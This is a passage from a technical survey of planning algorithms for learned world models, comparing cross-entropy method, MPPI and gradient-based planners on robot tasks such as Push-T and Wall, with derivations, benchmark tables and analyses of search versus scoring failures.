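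The experiment also makes search failures harder to separate from scoring failures. A scoring error in round one moves the proposal away from good plans, so in round four the planner may fail to try a plan that the model would have scored well. Round four on its own would then look like a search failure. The planner cannot make the experiment's correction itself, because it would have to execute every candidate to find the true elites. Cai and colleagues then tested a correction the planner can make, which uses the model's gradient inside CEM and can reduce only the search error.

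### A bound for search without a slope

Gao, Han and colleagues prove that a limited number of queries can defeat any sampling planner, even with a perfect model. Let a plan be a point in the unit cube $[0,1]^m$. Choose a target $a^\dagger$ uniformly at random in the cube, and let the cost be 0 within distance $\varepsilon$ of the target and some positive constant everywhere else. A planner makes $n$ queries, each of which may depend on the answers to the earlier ones, and then outputs a plan. The probability that any of these $n+1$ points lies within $\varepsilon$ of the target is at most

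$$(n+1)\, c_m\, \varepsilon^m,$$

where $c_m$ is the volume of a ball of radius 1 in $m$ dimensions.

To prove the bound, fix the planner's random numbers. Until a query hits the target ball, every answer is the same constant, so the planner's queries $x_1, \dots, x_n$ and its output are the same points wherever the target is. The planner can therefore succeed only if the target lies within $\varepsilon$ of one of these $n+1$ points. The balls of radius $\varepsilon$ around them have a total volume of at most $(n+1)c_m\varepsilon^m$. Since the target is uniform in a cube of volume 1, the probability of success is at most this volume. Averaging over the planner's random numbers does not change the bound.

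The bound tightens quickly as the plan gets longer. The table is for a root-mean-square error of at most 0.1 per number, so $\varepsilon = 0.1\sqrt{m}$, and a planner limited to 9,000 queries.

| Numbers in the plan | Upper bound on the probability of success |
|---|---|
| 4 | above 1, so no restriction |
| 10 | 23% |
| 20 | 0.002% |
| 50 | 5 × 10<sup>−17</sup> |

With plans of 50 numbers, even a 50% chance of finding one that works would take about 10<sup>20</sup> queries. Improving the world model would not help, because the model in this construction is already perfect, with a cost of zero exactly where the plan works. Gradients would not help either, because the cost is flat inside and outside the ball of working plans.

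This is a worst case. The full theorem fixes the budget first and then picks a target ball too small for that budget to find. The proof also requires every miss to return the same answer, which isn't the case when the cost has a slope. If the cost is the squared distance to the target, subtracting the costs of two queries gives a linear equation for the target's position. A planner that knew the cost had this form could locate a target in 50 dimensions exactly with 51 queries.

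CEM does well on such a cost without knowing its form. In the 50-number example with the target 1 away from the proposal's centre in every number, an error below 0.1 corresponded to about 170 bits. By an approximate calculation, CEM with 300 candidates and 30 elites reaches that error in about a dozen rounds.

The bound also assumes that the target is equally likely to be anywhere, so it does not apply to a planner that starts near a plan that worked in a similar situation.

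### Path-integral control

Grady Williams and colleagues developed MPPI in the 2010s. Like CEM, it draws candidates $a_1, \dots, a_n$ from a Gaussian proposal and scores them. It then gives each candidate the weight

$$w_j = \frac{e^{-C(a_j)/\lambda}}{\sum_k e^{-C(a_k)/\lambda}}$$

and moves the mean to the weighted average $\sum_j w_j a_j$. The number $\lambda$ is the temperature. The name comes from physics, where the same formula, the Boltzmann distribution, gives the probabilities of states with different energies. Terver and colleagues use it in the planner of their JEPA library, with the predicted cost as the energy.

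The weights are the solution to an optimization problem. Let $p$ be the proposal, and look for a distribution $q$ over plans that has a low expected cost without moving far from $p$:

$$\min_q F(q), \qquad F(q) = \mathbb{E}_{a \sim q}[C(a)] + \lambda\, D(q \,\|\, p).$$

Here $D$ is the KL divergence, so $\lambda$ is the price of one nat of divergence in units of cost. Now define

$$q^*(a) = \frac{p(a)\, e^{-C(a)/\lambda}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \mathbb{E}_{a \sim p}\left[e^{-C(a)/\lambda}\right].$$

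Taking logarithms gives $C(a) = -\lambda \ln \frac{q^*(a)}{p(a)} - \lambda \ln Z$. Substituting this into $F$ gives

$$F(q) = \lambda\, D(q \,\|\, q^*) - \lambda \ln Z.$$

The last term does not depend on $q$, and the divergence is zero at $q = q^*$ and positive otherwise, so $q^*$ is the solution. The planner cannot sample from $q^*$ directly, but it has samples from $p$, and each is $e^{-C(a)/\lambda}/Z$ times as likely under $q^*$ as under $p$. Dividing these factors by their sum gives the weights $w_j$, and the weighted average of the samples estimates the mean of $q^*$.

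### Four candidates

Suppose the planner has drawn four candidates with costs 1, 2, 3 and 4. The effective sample size, $1/\sum_j w_j^2$, measures how many candidates contribute to the average. It equals 4 if all weights are equal and 1 if one candidate has all the weight. The divergence is relative to equal weights.

| Temperature | Weights | Average cost | Divergence (nats) | Effective sample size |
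|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.865, 0.117, 0.016, 0.002 | 1.16 | 0.93 | 1.3 |
| 1 | 0.644, 0.237, 0.087, 0.032 | 1.51 | 0.44 | 2.1 |
| 5 | 0.329, 0.270, 0.221, 0.181 | 2.25 | 0.02 | 3.8 |

As the temperature falls towards zero, all the weight goes to the candidate with cost 1, the divergence rises to $\ln 4 = 1.39$ nats, and MPPI just keeps the best of its samples. As the temperature grows without limit, the weights become equal and the average cost rises to 2.5. MPPI is then no longer searching, because the mean moves only through random variation in the sampled plans.

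CEM in effect gives a weight of $1/K$ to each of its elites, the best $K$ candidates, and zero to the others, so its effective sample size is $K$ in every round. These weights depend only on the order of the costs, so multiplying every cost by 10 doesn't change them. In MPPI, the same change is equivalent to dividing the temperature by 10. A temperature is therefore hard to interpret without the scale of the costs, which differs between encoders.

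A low temperature also makes the average noisier. With 50 numbers per plan, an average over 1.3 effective samples keeps most of the random scatter of a single sample, while an average over 30 removes more than 80% of it. Choosing MPPI's temperature therefore means balancing a strong preference for low-cost plans against this noise, and no single temperature suits every cost surface.

### Re-centring undoes the penalty

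The divergence penalty seems to keep MPPI close to its proposal, and in a single round it does. But the penalty is measured from the current proposal, and the planner replaces that proposal after every round. If the planner used $q^*$ itself as its next proposal, the factors $e^{-C(a)/\lambda}$ would multiply from round to round, and after $I$ rounds the distribution would be

$$q_I(a) \propto p(a)\, e^{-I\,C(a)/\lambda}.$$

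This is the result of one round at temperature $\lambda/I$. In the example with four candidates, one round at temperature 5 weights the candidates almost equally, but 30 rounds at that temperature are equivalent to one round at temperature 1/6, which puts about 99.8% of the weight on the best candidate.

Many MPPI planners keep a Gaussian of fixed width and move only its mean. Fu and Ning (2026), in *Control-Geometry Straightening for Sampling-Based Latent Planning*, analyse this case for a model with linear dynamics and a quadratic cost. With unlimited samples, each update multiplies the distance between the mean and the best plan by

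$$\frac{1}{1 + \sigma^2 h/\lambda},$$

where $\sigma$ is the width of the proposal and $h$ is the curvature of the cost in the direction in question. The factor is below 1 at any temperature, as long as the cost has some curvature. A higher temperature therefore slows the search without changing where it ends.

For example, suppose the best plan differs from the first proposal by one standard deviation in each of 50 numbers, and the temperature is chosen so that the factor is 0.8. The first round moves the proposal by 1 nat of divergence, and later rounds move it by less. The divergences between successive proposals add up to 2.8 nats. But after 30 rounds the mean has nearly reached the best plan, and the divergence from the first proposal is 25 nats, about 36 bits.

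To keep the penalty, the planner would have to measure it from the first proposal in every round by multiplying each weight by $p_0(a)/p_i(a)$, the ratio of the first proposal's density to the current one's. The mean in the example would then stop a fifth of the way to the best plan, no matter how many rounds followed. The weights in *MODIP* (2026), which applies MPPI to robot policies, and in *Skill-JEPA* don't include this factor, so the temperature in these planners controls how fast and how noisily the search proceeds but doesn't limit how far it ends up from its starting distribution.

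With a limited number of samples, Fu and Ning's bound on the remaining cost is made up of the starting error, which shrinks with every round, and sampling noise, which shrinks only with more candidates per round. They also trained LeWM with an extra term that makes the cost curve about equally in all the directions that matter, so that none converges much more slowly than the others. With 128 candidates per round, this raised the success rate by up to 20 percentage points.

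### Four planners with the same budget

Couso Coddou and colleagues used LeWM to compare CEM, iCEM, MPPI and a planner that draws 9,000 plans at once and keeps the best. Each planner used 9,000 queries per decision. The table shows success rates in percent, averaged over goals 20, 40, 60 and 80 steps away.

| Planner | Cube | Push-T | Reacher | Two-Rooms | All four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
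| CEM | 55 | 48 | 78 | 62 | 60 |
| iCEM | 41 | 23 | 19 | 33 | 29 |
| MPPI | 43 | 33 | 39 | 42 | 39 |
| One round of 9,000 | 50 | 36 | 71 | 73 | 57 |

The single round comes within 3 points of CEM on average and beats it in Two-Rooms, where a point has to reach a goal through a door. This is surprising because each plan has 40 to 400 numbers, so 9,000 random draws cover almost none of the possible plans. The likely reason is that success depends on the outcome, and many plans lead to the same one. A moving point's final position, for example, depends mostly on the sum of its steps, which is two numbers. CEM's refinement helps more on Push-T, where the contact between pusher and block matters. With goals 20 steps away, CEM succeeded there in 96% of trials and the single round in 79%.

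The poor results of iCEM and MPPI reflect the settings more than the methods. Each planner used one set of settings for all tasks. MPPI kept its width at 1 for all 30 rounds with a temperature of 0.5, so its samples were as scattered in the last round as in the first, and it could not become precise. iCEM carried nothing over from one decision to the next, although reusing elites between decisions is one of its claimed advantages.

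All of these planners depend heavily on the plans they start with. Couso Coddou and colleagues changed the first proposal by letting the planner search over short learned movements instead of raw actions. This raised the single-round score by an average of 21 points, about seven times as much as CEM's refinement had added with raw actions.

### TD-MPC2's mixture of random and learned plans

TD-MPC2 trains a policy, a network that outputs an action directly, together with its world model, and uses it to give the planner better starting plans. According to *TD-MPC2* (2023), the planner is a form of MPPI that draws a fraction of its candidates from this policy and the rest from a Gaussian. It adds a learned estimate of all later reward to the rewards predicted over a short horizon, so it also accounts for what happens beyond that horizon.

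*The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives TD-MPC2's planning procedure in pseudocode. The policy picks a noisy action for the current latent, the model predicts the next latent, and this repeats until the plan is complete. The planner adds random plans drawn from a Gaussian, scores all the plans, keeps the elites and weights them exponentially by their scores. It then refits the Gaussian's mean and width, combining CEM's selection with MPPI's weights. The Gaussian's starting mean comes from the previous decision, shifted forward by one step. TD-MPC2 draws the first action at random from the final Gaussian instead of taking its mean.

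Two other papers list their settings for this planner or close relatives of it. *A KL-regularization Framework for Learning to Plan with Adaptive Priors* (2025) uses a horizon of 3 actions, 512 candidates per round, 24 of them from the policy, 64 elites, a temperature of 1 and a width between 0.05 and 2. *TD-M(PC)²* (2025), whose method is a variant of TD-MPC2, uses the same horizon, width range and numbers of candidates and elites. The first paper uses 8 rounds, or 4,096 queries per decision, and the second uses 6 rounds, or 3,072 queries.

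The policy's 24 plans are under 5% of the candidates, but they can fill more than a third of the elite set. This probably matters a great deal in TD-MPC2's hardest tasks. A simulated dog has 38 numbers per action, so even a plan of 3 actions has 114 numbers, and random candidates will rarely move all its joints in a coordinated way. If the policy's plans score best, the refit pulls the Gaussian towards them, and the next round's random candidates fall near plans that already work tolerably. The same pull ties the search to the policy, because it also happens when the policy's plans are mediocre but better than random ones.

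The original version of the system, in *Temporal Difference Learning for Model Predictive Control* (2022), also deliberately restricted the search. Early in training the planner looked only one step ahead, and the horizon grew linearly to its full length. The designers did this because the model is inaccurate at first, so a longer search would mostly follow its errors.

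## Gradient planners: descending through the world model

CEM and MPPI treat the world model as a black box that returns a cost for every plan. Because the model is a neural network, it is also possible to calculate how the predicted cost would respond to a small change in each number of the plan. Gradient planners use these slopes to improve a plan step by step. They need far fewer queries than a sampling planner when the cost surface is smooth and has one valley, but they often fail on the cost surfaces of actual world models.

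### The update rule

A gradient planner starts from some plan $a$, often random numbers, and repeats the update

$$a \leftarrow a - \eta\, \nabla_a C(a),$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and $\nabla_a C(a)$ contains the slope of the predicted cost for every number in the plan. The planner gets the slopes by backpropagation, the method that also trains neural networks.

Each update takes two passes through the network. In the forward pass, the predictor $f$ works through the plan, $\hat z_{t+1} = f(\hat z_t, a_t)$, until it reaches the final latent $\hat z_H$. This is the same rollout that a sampling planner uses to score a plan. The backward pass carries the remaining error, $\hat z_H - z_g$, through the same predictor calls in reverse order. For the action at step $t$ this gives

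$$\frac{\partial C}{\partial a_t} = 2\, B_t^{\top} A_{t+1}^{\top} A_{t+2}^{\top} \cdots A_{H-1}^{\top}\, (\hat z_H - z_g).$$

The matrix $A_k$ contains the derivatives of the predictor's output with respect to the latent at step $k$, and $B_t$ contains the derivatives with respect to the action at step $t$.

The forward and backward passes together usually take two to four times as long as a rollout alone, however many numbers the plan has. The planner also has to keep the intermediate results of the whole rollout in memory. Without backpropagation, it could estimate the same slopes by changing one number at a time, which would take 51 rollouts for a plan of 50 numbers.

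If the cost is the squared distance to a target plan of 50 numbers, one gradient update with $\eta = 0.5$ reaches the target exactly, while CEM needs about a dozen rounds of 300 rollouts to get close.

Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning*, gave a gradient planner 100 updates per decision and CEM the usual 9,000 rollouts. If an update takes as much computation as three rollouts, the gradient planner did about a thirtieth of CEM's computation. It took roughly a tenth of the time. Time presumably fell less than computation because a graphics card can evaluate CEM's 300 candidates in parallel, while the updates must run one after another.

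### Local minima

Gradient descent lowers the predicted cost from its starting point and stops at the nearest local minimum. Terver and colleagues describe two ways this goes wrong in Wall, a task in which an agent has to reach a point in one of two rooms joined by a door. In some episodes the agent runs into the wall and never gets through the door. In others it starts near the edge of the picture and moves to the border, where the predicted cost has a local minimum unrelated to the goal.

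In *Parallel Stochastic Gradient-Based Planning for World Models*, Psenka, Rabbat and colleagues (2026) measured the distance to the goal latent along a successful trajectory and found that it rose before it fell. A planner that starts with a plan heading straight for the goal would have to temporarily increase the plan's cost to find this route, and plain gradient descent with small steps never does.

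Adding random noise to the plan after each update can help it escape a valley. The planner of Terver and colleagues adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.003, while the starting plans have a standard deviation of 1. Over 500 updates, the noise typically moves each number in the plan by only about 0.07, which is unlikely to carry the plan into another valley. CEM has an advantage because its first 300 candidates cover several valleys.

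### Gradients that explode or vanish

The formula for the slope contains one matrix $A$ for every later step. The slope for an early action grows exponentially with the horizon if each matrix stretches the error a little, and vanishes if each shrinks it.

Psenka and colleagues prove a version of this for a linear model, $s_{t+1} = A s_t + B a_t$. Suppose the transpose of $A$ has a real eigenvalue $\lambda$ larger than 1 in absolute value and the actions can influence the corresponding direction. The largest curvature of the cost over $T$ steps is then at least

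$$2 \mu^2 |\lambda|^{2(T-1)},$$

where $\mu$ measures how strongly an action can push in that direction. Gradient descent is stable only if its step size is less than 2 divided by the largest curvature. With $\lambda = 1.5$, going from 8 predictor calls to 16 raises the bound about 660 times, so the guaranteed-safe step size shrinks by the same factor. Progress in the directions where the cost curves gently then almost stops.

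With an eigenvalue of 0.7, the slope shrinks instead as it passes back through the predictor. In a plan of 16 predictor calls, the slope for the first action is about 0.5% of the slope for the last. Gradient descent would adjust the end of the plan and leave the beginning nearly unchanged, although the beginning may determine whether the pusher goes round the correct side of the block.

The same stretching also affects the accuracy of the forecast. Terver and colleagues consider a predictor that makes an error of at most $\delta$ per call when its input is correct, and that multiplies an existing error by at most $\Lambda$. They show that after $H$ calls the error is at most

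$$\delta\, \frac{\Lambda^{H} - 1}{\Lambda - 1}.$$

With $\Lambda = 1.5$ this allows an error of $49\delta$ after 8 calls and about $1{,}300\delta$ after 16. These are worst cases, and real errors partly cancel. Terver and colleagues suggest limiting each layer of the network so that $\Lambda$ stays near 1, but did not test this. The limit would stop slopes from exploding but not from vanishing.

### Directions the network never learned

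Changes too faint for a person to notice can make an image classifier give a photograph a completely wrong label. They work because they follow the classifier's gradient in directions in which real photographs don't vary, where training didn't constrain the output. A world model has the same weakness. Psenka and colleagues took latents far from the goal and moved each a tiny distance along the gradient. From the altered latent, the model predicted that the robot would reach the goal in one step with an action of zero.

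Gradients find such flaws easily partly because the space has many dimensions. In $d$ dimensions, a step along the gradient changes the cost about $\sqrt d$ times as much as a typical random step of the same length. That factor is about 7 for a plan of 50 numbers and about 270 for DINO-WM's latent of about 75,000 numbers. This is consistent with the observation of Psenka and colleagues that gradients with respect to actions behave better than gradients with respect to states. A planner that changes only actions cannot alter a latent directly, but its gradients still pass through the derivatives with respect to the latents.

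To measure how much the resulting plans exploit the model's errors, Agrawal and colleagues compared the plans' predicted and true costs on 50 unseen PointMaze trajectories, in which a ball has to reach a point in a maze. Gradient descent steadily reduced the predicted cost but not the true cost, so the gap widened with more updates. CEM showed practically no gap in this test, although longer sampling searches can produce adversarial plans too. CEM averages many scattered candidates, so a low cost that depends on one exact combination of action values usually has little influence on the result.

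### Four planners on eight tasks

Terver and colleagues compared CEM, plain gradient descent, Adam and Nevergrad. Adam is gradient descent that adjusts the step for each number to the recent size of its slopes. Nevergrad, a library of optimizers that need no gradients, selected a simplified form of CMA-ES in all of these tests. Like CEM, this method refits a Gaussian, but it narrowed the Gaussian more slowly in these tests.

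The table shows the results for their best model with the squared-distance cost. In Metaworld, a simulated robot arm has to reach a point, with or without a wall in the way. Robocasa is a simulated kitchen that was not in the model's training data, which came from DROID, a collection of recordings of real robots. The figures are success rates in percent, except on DROID, where the planner's actions were never run on a robot and the score measures how closely they match the recorded ones.

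| Task | CEM | Nevergrad | Adam | Gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointMaze | 83.9 | 72.7 | 17.7 | 17.7 |
| Wall | 78.8 | 35.4 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Push-T | 70.2 | 48.0 | 9.0 | 9.1 |
| Metaworld, reach | 58.2 | 29.3 | 55.3 | 55.3 |
| Metaworld, reach past a wall | 41.6 | 21.0 | 39.7 | 39.7 |
| Robocasa, reach | 25.4 | 30.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Robocasa, place | 30.7 | 36.9 | 10.5 | 10.5 |
| DROID (action score) | 48.2 | 39.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

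Gradient search is close to CEM only on Metaworld. With the older DINO-WM model it was well ahead there, at 62.2% against 44.8% on reaching and 50.0% against 35.1% on reaching with the wall. Terver and colleagues attribute this to Metaworld's smooth cost surface, on which a planner can approach the goal directly. Replanning may matter as much. On Metaworld the planner replans about every 15 steps of a 100-step episode, which gives it several chances to recover from a poor plan, while on PointMaze, Wall and Push-T it makes a single plan.

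Nevergrad's lead on Robocasa is too small to mean much, because success there fluctuated by 8 to 17 percentage points between training epochs. Nevergrad's main advantage is that it needed no tuning, whereas Terver and colleagues chose CEM's settings after a careful grid search and found that success was very sensitive to them.

The columns for Adam and gradient descent are nearly identical, which is odd because the two usually take very different steps. Something they share, such as the starting plans or the step size of 1, probably affected the results more than the update rule did.

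Other groups obtained much better results from gradient descent on similar tasks. With DINO-WM-type models, it solved 0.1% of Wall tasks in Terver and colleagues' tests, 80% in Agrawal and colleagues' and over 90% in Psenka and colleagues'. The conditions differed greatly. Terver and colleagues drew the start and the goal at random and planned once. Agrawal and colleagues placed the goal 25 steps away, replanned up to ten times and also rewarded progress at intermediate steps. Psenka and colleagues tuned every planner for each task and horizon, and state that they measured success under the learned world model. The zeros in the table therefore show that gradient planning is fragile, but they are not a fair estimate of what a tuned gradient planner can do.

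### Retraining the model

If the planner takes the model into regions outside its training data, one remedy is to train the model there. Agrawal and colleagues did this with a method they call online world modeling. They used gradient descent to plan between the start and end of recorded trajectories, executed the plans in a simulator and recorded what happened. They then retrained the predictor on these corrected trajectories.

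Their other method, adversarial world modeling, needs no simulator. For every recorded transition from a latent $z_t$ to the next latent $z_{t+1}$ under an action $a_t$, it looks for small changes $\delta_z$ and $\delta_a$ that make the prediction as bad as possible, and trains the model to predict the correct outcome anyway:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{\delta_z,\, \delta_a} \lVert f_\theta(z_t + \delta_z,\; a_t + \delta_a) - z_{t+1} \rVert^2\right].$$

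The changes have to stay within a small box around the recorded values. The method finds them by starting at a random point in the box and taking one step uphill in the prediction error, so training needs only twice the usual number of backward passes. The model learns to give nearly the same prediction for nearby inputs, which removes steep slopes that correspond to nothing real. A large box also teaches the model to ignore real differences between scenes. In one test on Wall, large changes to the latent clearly reduced the success rate.

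The table gives the results with replanning. The last column shows CEM on the original model. The first four tasks are measured by success rate, in percent. Rope and Granular, in which a robot arm pushes a rope or a pile of particles into shape, are measured by a similarity score from 0 to 100.

| Task | Gradient, original model | Gradient, online | Gradient, adversarial | CEM, original model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
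| Push-T | 76 | 76 | 92 | 92 |
| PointMaze | 68 | 88 | 98 | 92 |
| Wall | 80 | 80 | 96 | 82 |
| Reacher | 42 | not run | 76 | 66 |
| Rope | 17.7 | not run | 39.5 | 39.5 |
| Granular | 74.1 | not run | 78.7 | 80.3 |

Training on the planner's own mistakes helped only in PointMaze, and even there it did not reduce the gap between predicted and true cost. On Push-T it hardly changed the shape of the cost surface. Adversarial training smoothed the surface and reduced the gap. Agrawal and colleagues conclude that more data and computing power alone will not make gradient planning viable. This conclusion is stronger than the experiment supports, because they retrained for only one pass over 500 to 6,000 new trajectories, and a longer cycle of planning and correction might do better.

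The comparison with CEM also changes both the planner and the model, because the gradient planner uses the adversarially trained model while CEM uses the original. CEM might do better with the adversarially trained model too. With 50 trials per task, the gradient planner's lead over CEM is three successes in PointMaze and seven in Wall.

Adversarial training also helped LeWM. Gradient planning with LeWM rose from 72% to 82% on Push-T and from 74% to 80% on Wall.

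### Optimizing the states as well as the actions

GRASP, the planner of Psenka and colleagues, leaves the model unchanged and reformulates the search. Instead of rolling the model forward, it treats the intermediate latents $s_1, \dots, s_{H-1}$ as numbers it can choose freely, along with the actions. It fixes $s_0$ at the current latent and $s_H$ at the goal, and penalizes every step that the model considers impossible:

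$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \lVert f(s_t, a_t) - s_{t+1} \rVert^2.$$

The sum is zero exactly when the actions lead from the start to the goal according to the model. Each term involves only neighbouring latents, so the predictor calls can all run in parallel, and the long product of matrices disappears. For linear models, Psenka and colleagues prove a bound on the largest curvature that does not depend on the horizon.

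The free latents create a new problem, because gradient descent can now shift them directly into adversarial positions. GRASP therefore blocks the gradient through the predictor's latent input. Writing $\bar s_t$ for a latent that the gradient calculation treats as a constant, the cost becomes

$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \lVert f(\bar s_t, a_t) - s_{t+1} \rVert^2 + \gamma \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \lVert f(\bar s_t, a_t) - z_g \rVert^2.$$

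The second sum is needed because blocking the gradient also stops goal information from travelling back along the plan. This sum pulls every predicted step towards the goal, which brings back some of the greedy behaviour that GRASP is meant to avoid. Random noise on the latents counteracts this by letting the search try other intermediate scenes.

Psenka and colleagues also prove a limitation of this repair. No differentiable cost can ignore the model's gradient with respect to the state and still have exactly the feasible trajectories as its minima. GRASP therefore switches briefly to ordinary gradient descent through the full rollout after every 100 noisy updates.

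On Push-T with goals 40 steps away, removing parts of GRASP had very unequal effects:

| Version | Success (%) |
|---|---|
| Complete | 59.0 |
| Gradient through the latents allowed | 46.6 |
| No noise | 54.8 |
| No ordinary gradient descent | 1.6 |

With 500 trials per version, the effect of the noise could be due to chance. GRASP almost never succeeds without ordinary gradient descent, which succeeds 51.0% of the time on its own, so the new search mainly provides better starting points for that descent.

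### Better starting points

*Dream-MPC* (2026) starts from a learned policy's actions and improves them by following the gradient. A good policy starts the search near a good plan, so local minima matter less. But a gradient planner usually settles in a local minimum near its starting point, so if the policy always goes left of an obstacle, the refined plan probably will too.

CEM can also supply the starting point for gradient descent. Psenka and colleagues mention earlier planners that alternate rounds of CEM with gradient updates, so that sampling can find a good region and the updates can refine the plan within it. They leave combining GRASP with other planners to future work.

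### Horizon and action dimension

Psenka and colleagues give the clearest comparison over a range of horizons. Their Push-T plans have two numbers per step, and the table shows success rates in percent over 500 trials.

| Steps | Numbers in the plan | CEM | Gradient descent | GRASP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 100.0 | 99.2 | 100.0 |
| 20 | 40 | 96.0 | 88.4 | 89.2 |
| 30 | 60 | 76.0 | 69.0 | 75.2 |
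| 40 | 80 | 61.4 | 51.0 | 59.0 |
| 50 | 100 | 30.2 | 37.6 | 43.4 |
| 60 | 120 | 7.2 | 16.4 | 26.2 |
| 70 | 140 | 7.8 | 12.0 | 16.0 |
| 80 | 160 | 2.8 | 6.4 | 10.4 |

CEM does at least as well as both gradient planners up to 40 steps, but both overtake it at 50. At 80 steps GRASP succeeds almost four times as often as CEM, but still in only 52 of 500 trials, against 14 for CEM. If the success rates refer to the learned model, as Psenka and colleagues state, a failure means the planner did not find a plan that works even according to the model. Most of the decline in success at longer horizons would then come from failed search, although the model might also wrongly predict at those horizons that no plan reaches the goal.

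Gradient descent's speed advantage also depends on the horizon. Among successful trials with goals 10 steps away, gradient descent took a median of 0.5 seconds and CEM took 1.3. At 60 steps, gradient descent took 147 seconds, CEM 83 and GRASP 49.

Sampling gets harder as each action contains more numbers, even when the horizon stays the same. On a cost with a constant slope, a CEM round with 300 candidates and 30 elites shifts the mean by about 1.75 proposal widths in the useful direction, however many numbers the plan contains. Averaging the elites also leaves random scatter in the other directions, totaling about 1.3 widths for a plan of 50 numbers, 2.3 for 160 and 5.1 for 768. A gradient has no such scatter and takes about as many predictor calls to compute for 768 numbers as for 50.

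Agrawal and colleagues tested a problem of roughly this size. From first-person video of people moving, the planner had to find joint movements that reach a target body pose. Each action has 48 numbers, so a plan of 16 actions has 768. At the longest horizon, CEM ended further from the target pose than gradient descent, with or without adversarial training. CEM had only 1,280 candidates per plan, and more might have narrowed the difference.

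In these experiments, well-tuned CEM is usually the stronger search for plans of up to about 80 numbers, and gradient search is usually stronger for plans of 100 or more. This boundary comes mostly from one task, and it probably depends on what makes the plan long. Actions with more dimensions mainly hurt sampling, but longer horizons hurt both methods because they add local minima and lengthen the chain of derivatives. Gradient descent's success on Push-T fell from 99.2% to 6.4% as the horizon grew from 10 to 80 steps, so although it leads at long horizons, both methods mostly fail there.

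## How close planners come to the best plan by their own score

The optimality gap is the difference between the predicted cost of the plan a planner chooses and the lowest predicted cost of any plan. It measures how well the planner optimizes, whereas success rates measure how well it works on a task. The gap is hard to measure because the lowest predicted cost is usually unknown. The cost is computed by a neural network applied repeatedly to its own predictions, and nobody knows how many local minima the cost function has or how deep they are. Sampling gives the cost of only the plans that were tried, and a plan where the gradient is zero may be only a local minimum.

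Two limits on the gap are still easy to get. The predicted cost is a squared distance, which is never negative, so the gap can't be larger than the planner's own predicted cost. The gap is also at least the difference in predicted cost between the planner's plan and any better plan. In the earlier Push-T example, the expert's actions were a better plan, and the gap was between 0.24 and 0.33.

### Scoring a plan that works

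Jia and colleagues tested whether CEM's failures came from its search or from the model's scoring. For each task, they replayed the actions from a short stretch of a recorded demonstration (30 steps on Push-T) in the simulator and used the final frame as the goal image. The recorded actions therefore solve the task, and their true cost is zero. Whenever CEM failed, they compared the predicted cost of the recorded actions with the lowest predicted cost among CEM's candidates. They counted a search failure if the recorded actions had the lower predicted cost, and a scoring failure otherwise.

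They ran this test with DINO-WM, V-JEPA 2-AC and a model released by Terver and colleagues (JEPA-WM in the table). The goals on Wall are random, so there is no recording to replay, and they used a scripted path through the door instead.

| Task | World model | CEM failures | Of these, search failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T | DINO-WM | 34 of 96 | 29 |
| Push-T | JEPA-WM | 28 of 96 | 23 |
| Wall | DINO-WM | 25 of 64 | 19 |
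| Metaworld | DINO-WM | 67 of 112 | 0 |
| Metaworld | JEPA-WM | 85 of 112 | 0 |
| Robocasa | DINO-WM | 15 of 90 | 0 |
| Robocasa | V-JEPA 2-AC | 10 of 90 | 0 |

Most failures on Push-T and Wall are search failures. In the 19 search failures on Wall, the predicted cost of the path through the door was only 1.5% to 50% of CEM's lowest final predicted cost.

On a separate set of 64 Push-T tasks, however, most of CEM's successful plans had a lower predicted cost than the recorded actions, so the recorded actions are a useful reference but not the optimum. Whether CEM gets below their cost or stays well above it presumably depends on which valley of the cost function its proposal narrows in.

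On the same 64 tasks, Jia and colleagues executed 900 of CEM's 9,000 candidates per task, all those from rounds 1, 15 and 30. The candidate with the lowest predicted cost solved 44 tasks, and a perfect choice among the 900 would have solved only 47. In the other 17 tasks, none of the 900 worked, and the recorded actions had a lower predicted cost than all of them.

Jia and colleagues added 100 action sequences from other demonstrations with similar start and goal positions to CEM's final 300 candidates, then used the same predicted cost to choose among them all. Successes on the 96 Push-T tasks rose from 62 to 78 with DINO-WM and from 68 to 82 with JEPA-WM. All 30 repaired failures had been search failures, and the extra plans required about 1% more queries.

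Running CEM again from scratch had less effect. On 65 other Push-T tasks, Jia and colleagues ran it four times with different random numbers and kept the plan with the lowest predicted cost. This plan came from one of the three extra runs in 45 tasks, close to the 49 expected if all four runs were equally likely to produce it. So a single run usually misses a plan with lower predicted cost, but most of these improvements did not change the outcome, and successes rose only from 47 to 51.

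### How much the comparison proves

Write the predicted cost of a plan as its true cost plus a prediction error, $C(a) = C_{\text{true}}(a) + \epsilon(a)$. Let $\bar a$ be the recorded actions, with a true cost of zero, and let $a'$ be a failed candidate with a true cost of at least $\Delta$. In a scoring failure $C(\bar a) \ge C(a')$ for some such candidate, and it follows that

$$\epsilon(\bar a) - \epsilon(a') \;\ge\; \Delta.$$

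A scoring failure therefore means that the model's errors on the two plans must differ by at least as much as the plans' true costs do, however those errors arise.

The converse needs several. Jia and colleagues assume that the errors average zero, have a typical size $\sigma$ with thin tails, and are independent of the true costs and of which candidates the planner tries. If all $n$ candidates fail by at least $\Delta$, the test then reports a search failure with probability at least $1-\delta$ once

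$$\Delta \;\ge\; \sigma \sqrt{8 \ln \frac{2(n+1)}{\delta}}.$$

For 9,000 candidates and a probability of 95%, $\Delta$ has to be about ten times $\sigma$. CEM violates the independence assumption because its later candidates move towards plans that the model scores too highly.

A search failure shows that CEM would have chosen a particular working plan if it had tried it, but a larger search might not find that plan. In a scoring failure, the planner may not have reached the minimum, because plans with an even lower predicted cost may exist. The result also depends on which working plan serves as the reference, although this mattered little on Robocasa, where Jia and colleagues replaced the recorded actions with 739 other successful plans and none turned a scoring failure into a search failure.

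### Failures with a better score than the solution

On Metaworld, CEM always found at least one plan that scored at least as well as the recorded solution. With DINO-WM, the median predicted cost in the failed tasks was 0.32 for CEM's lowest-cost candidate and 0.58 for the recorded actions. Across all 112 tasks, the frames that CEM's lowest-cost candidates reached had a median true cost of 0.63.

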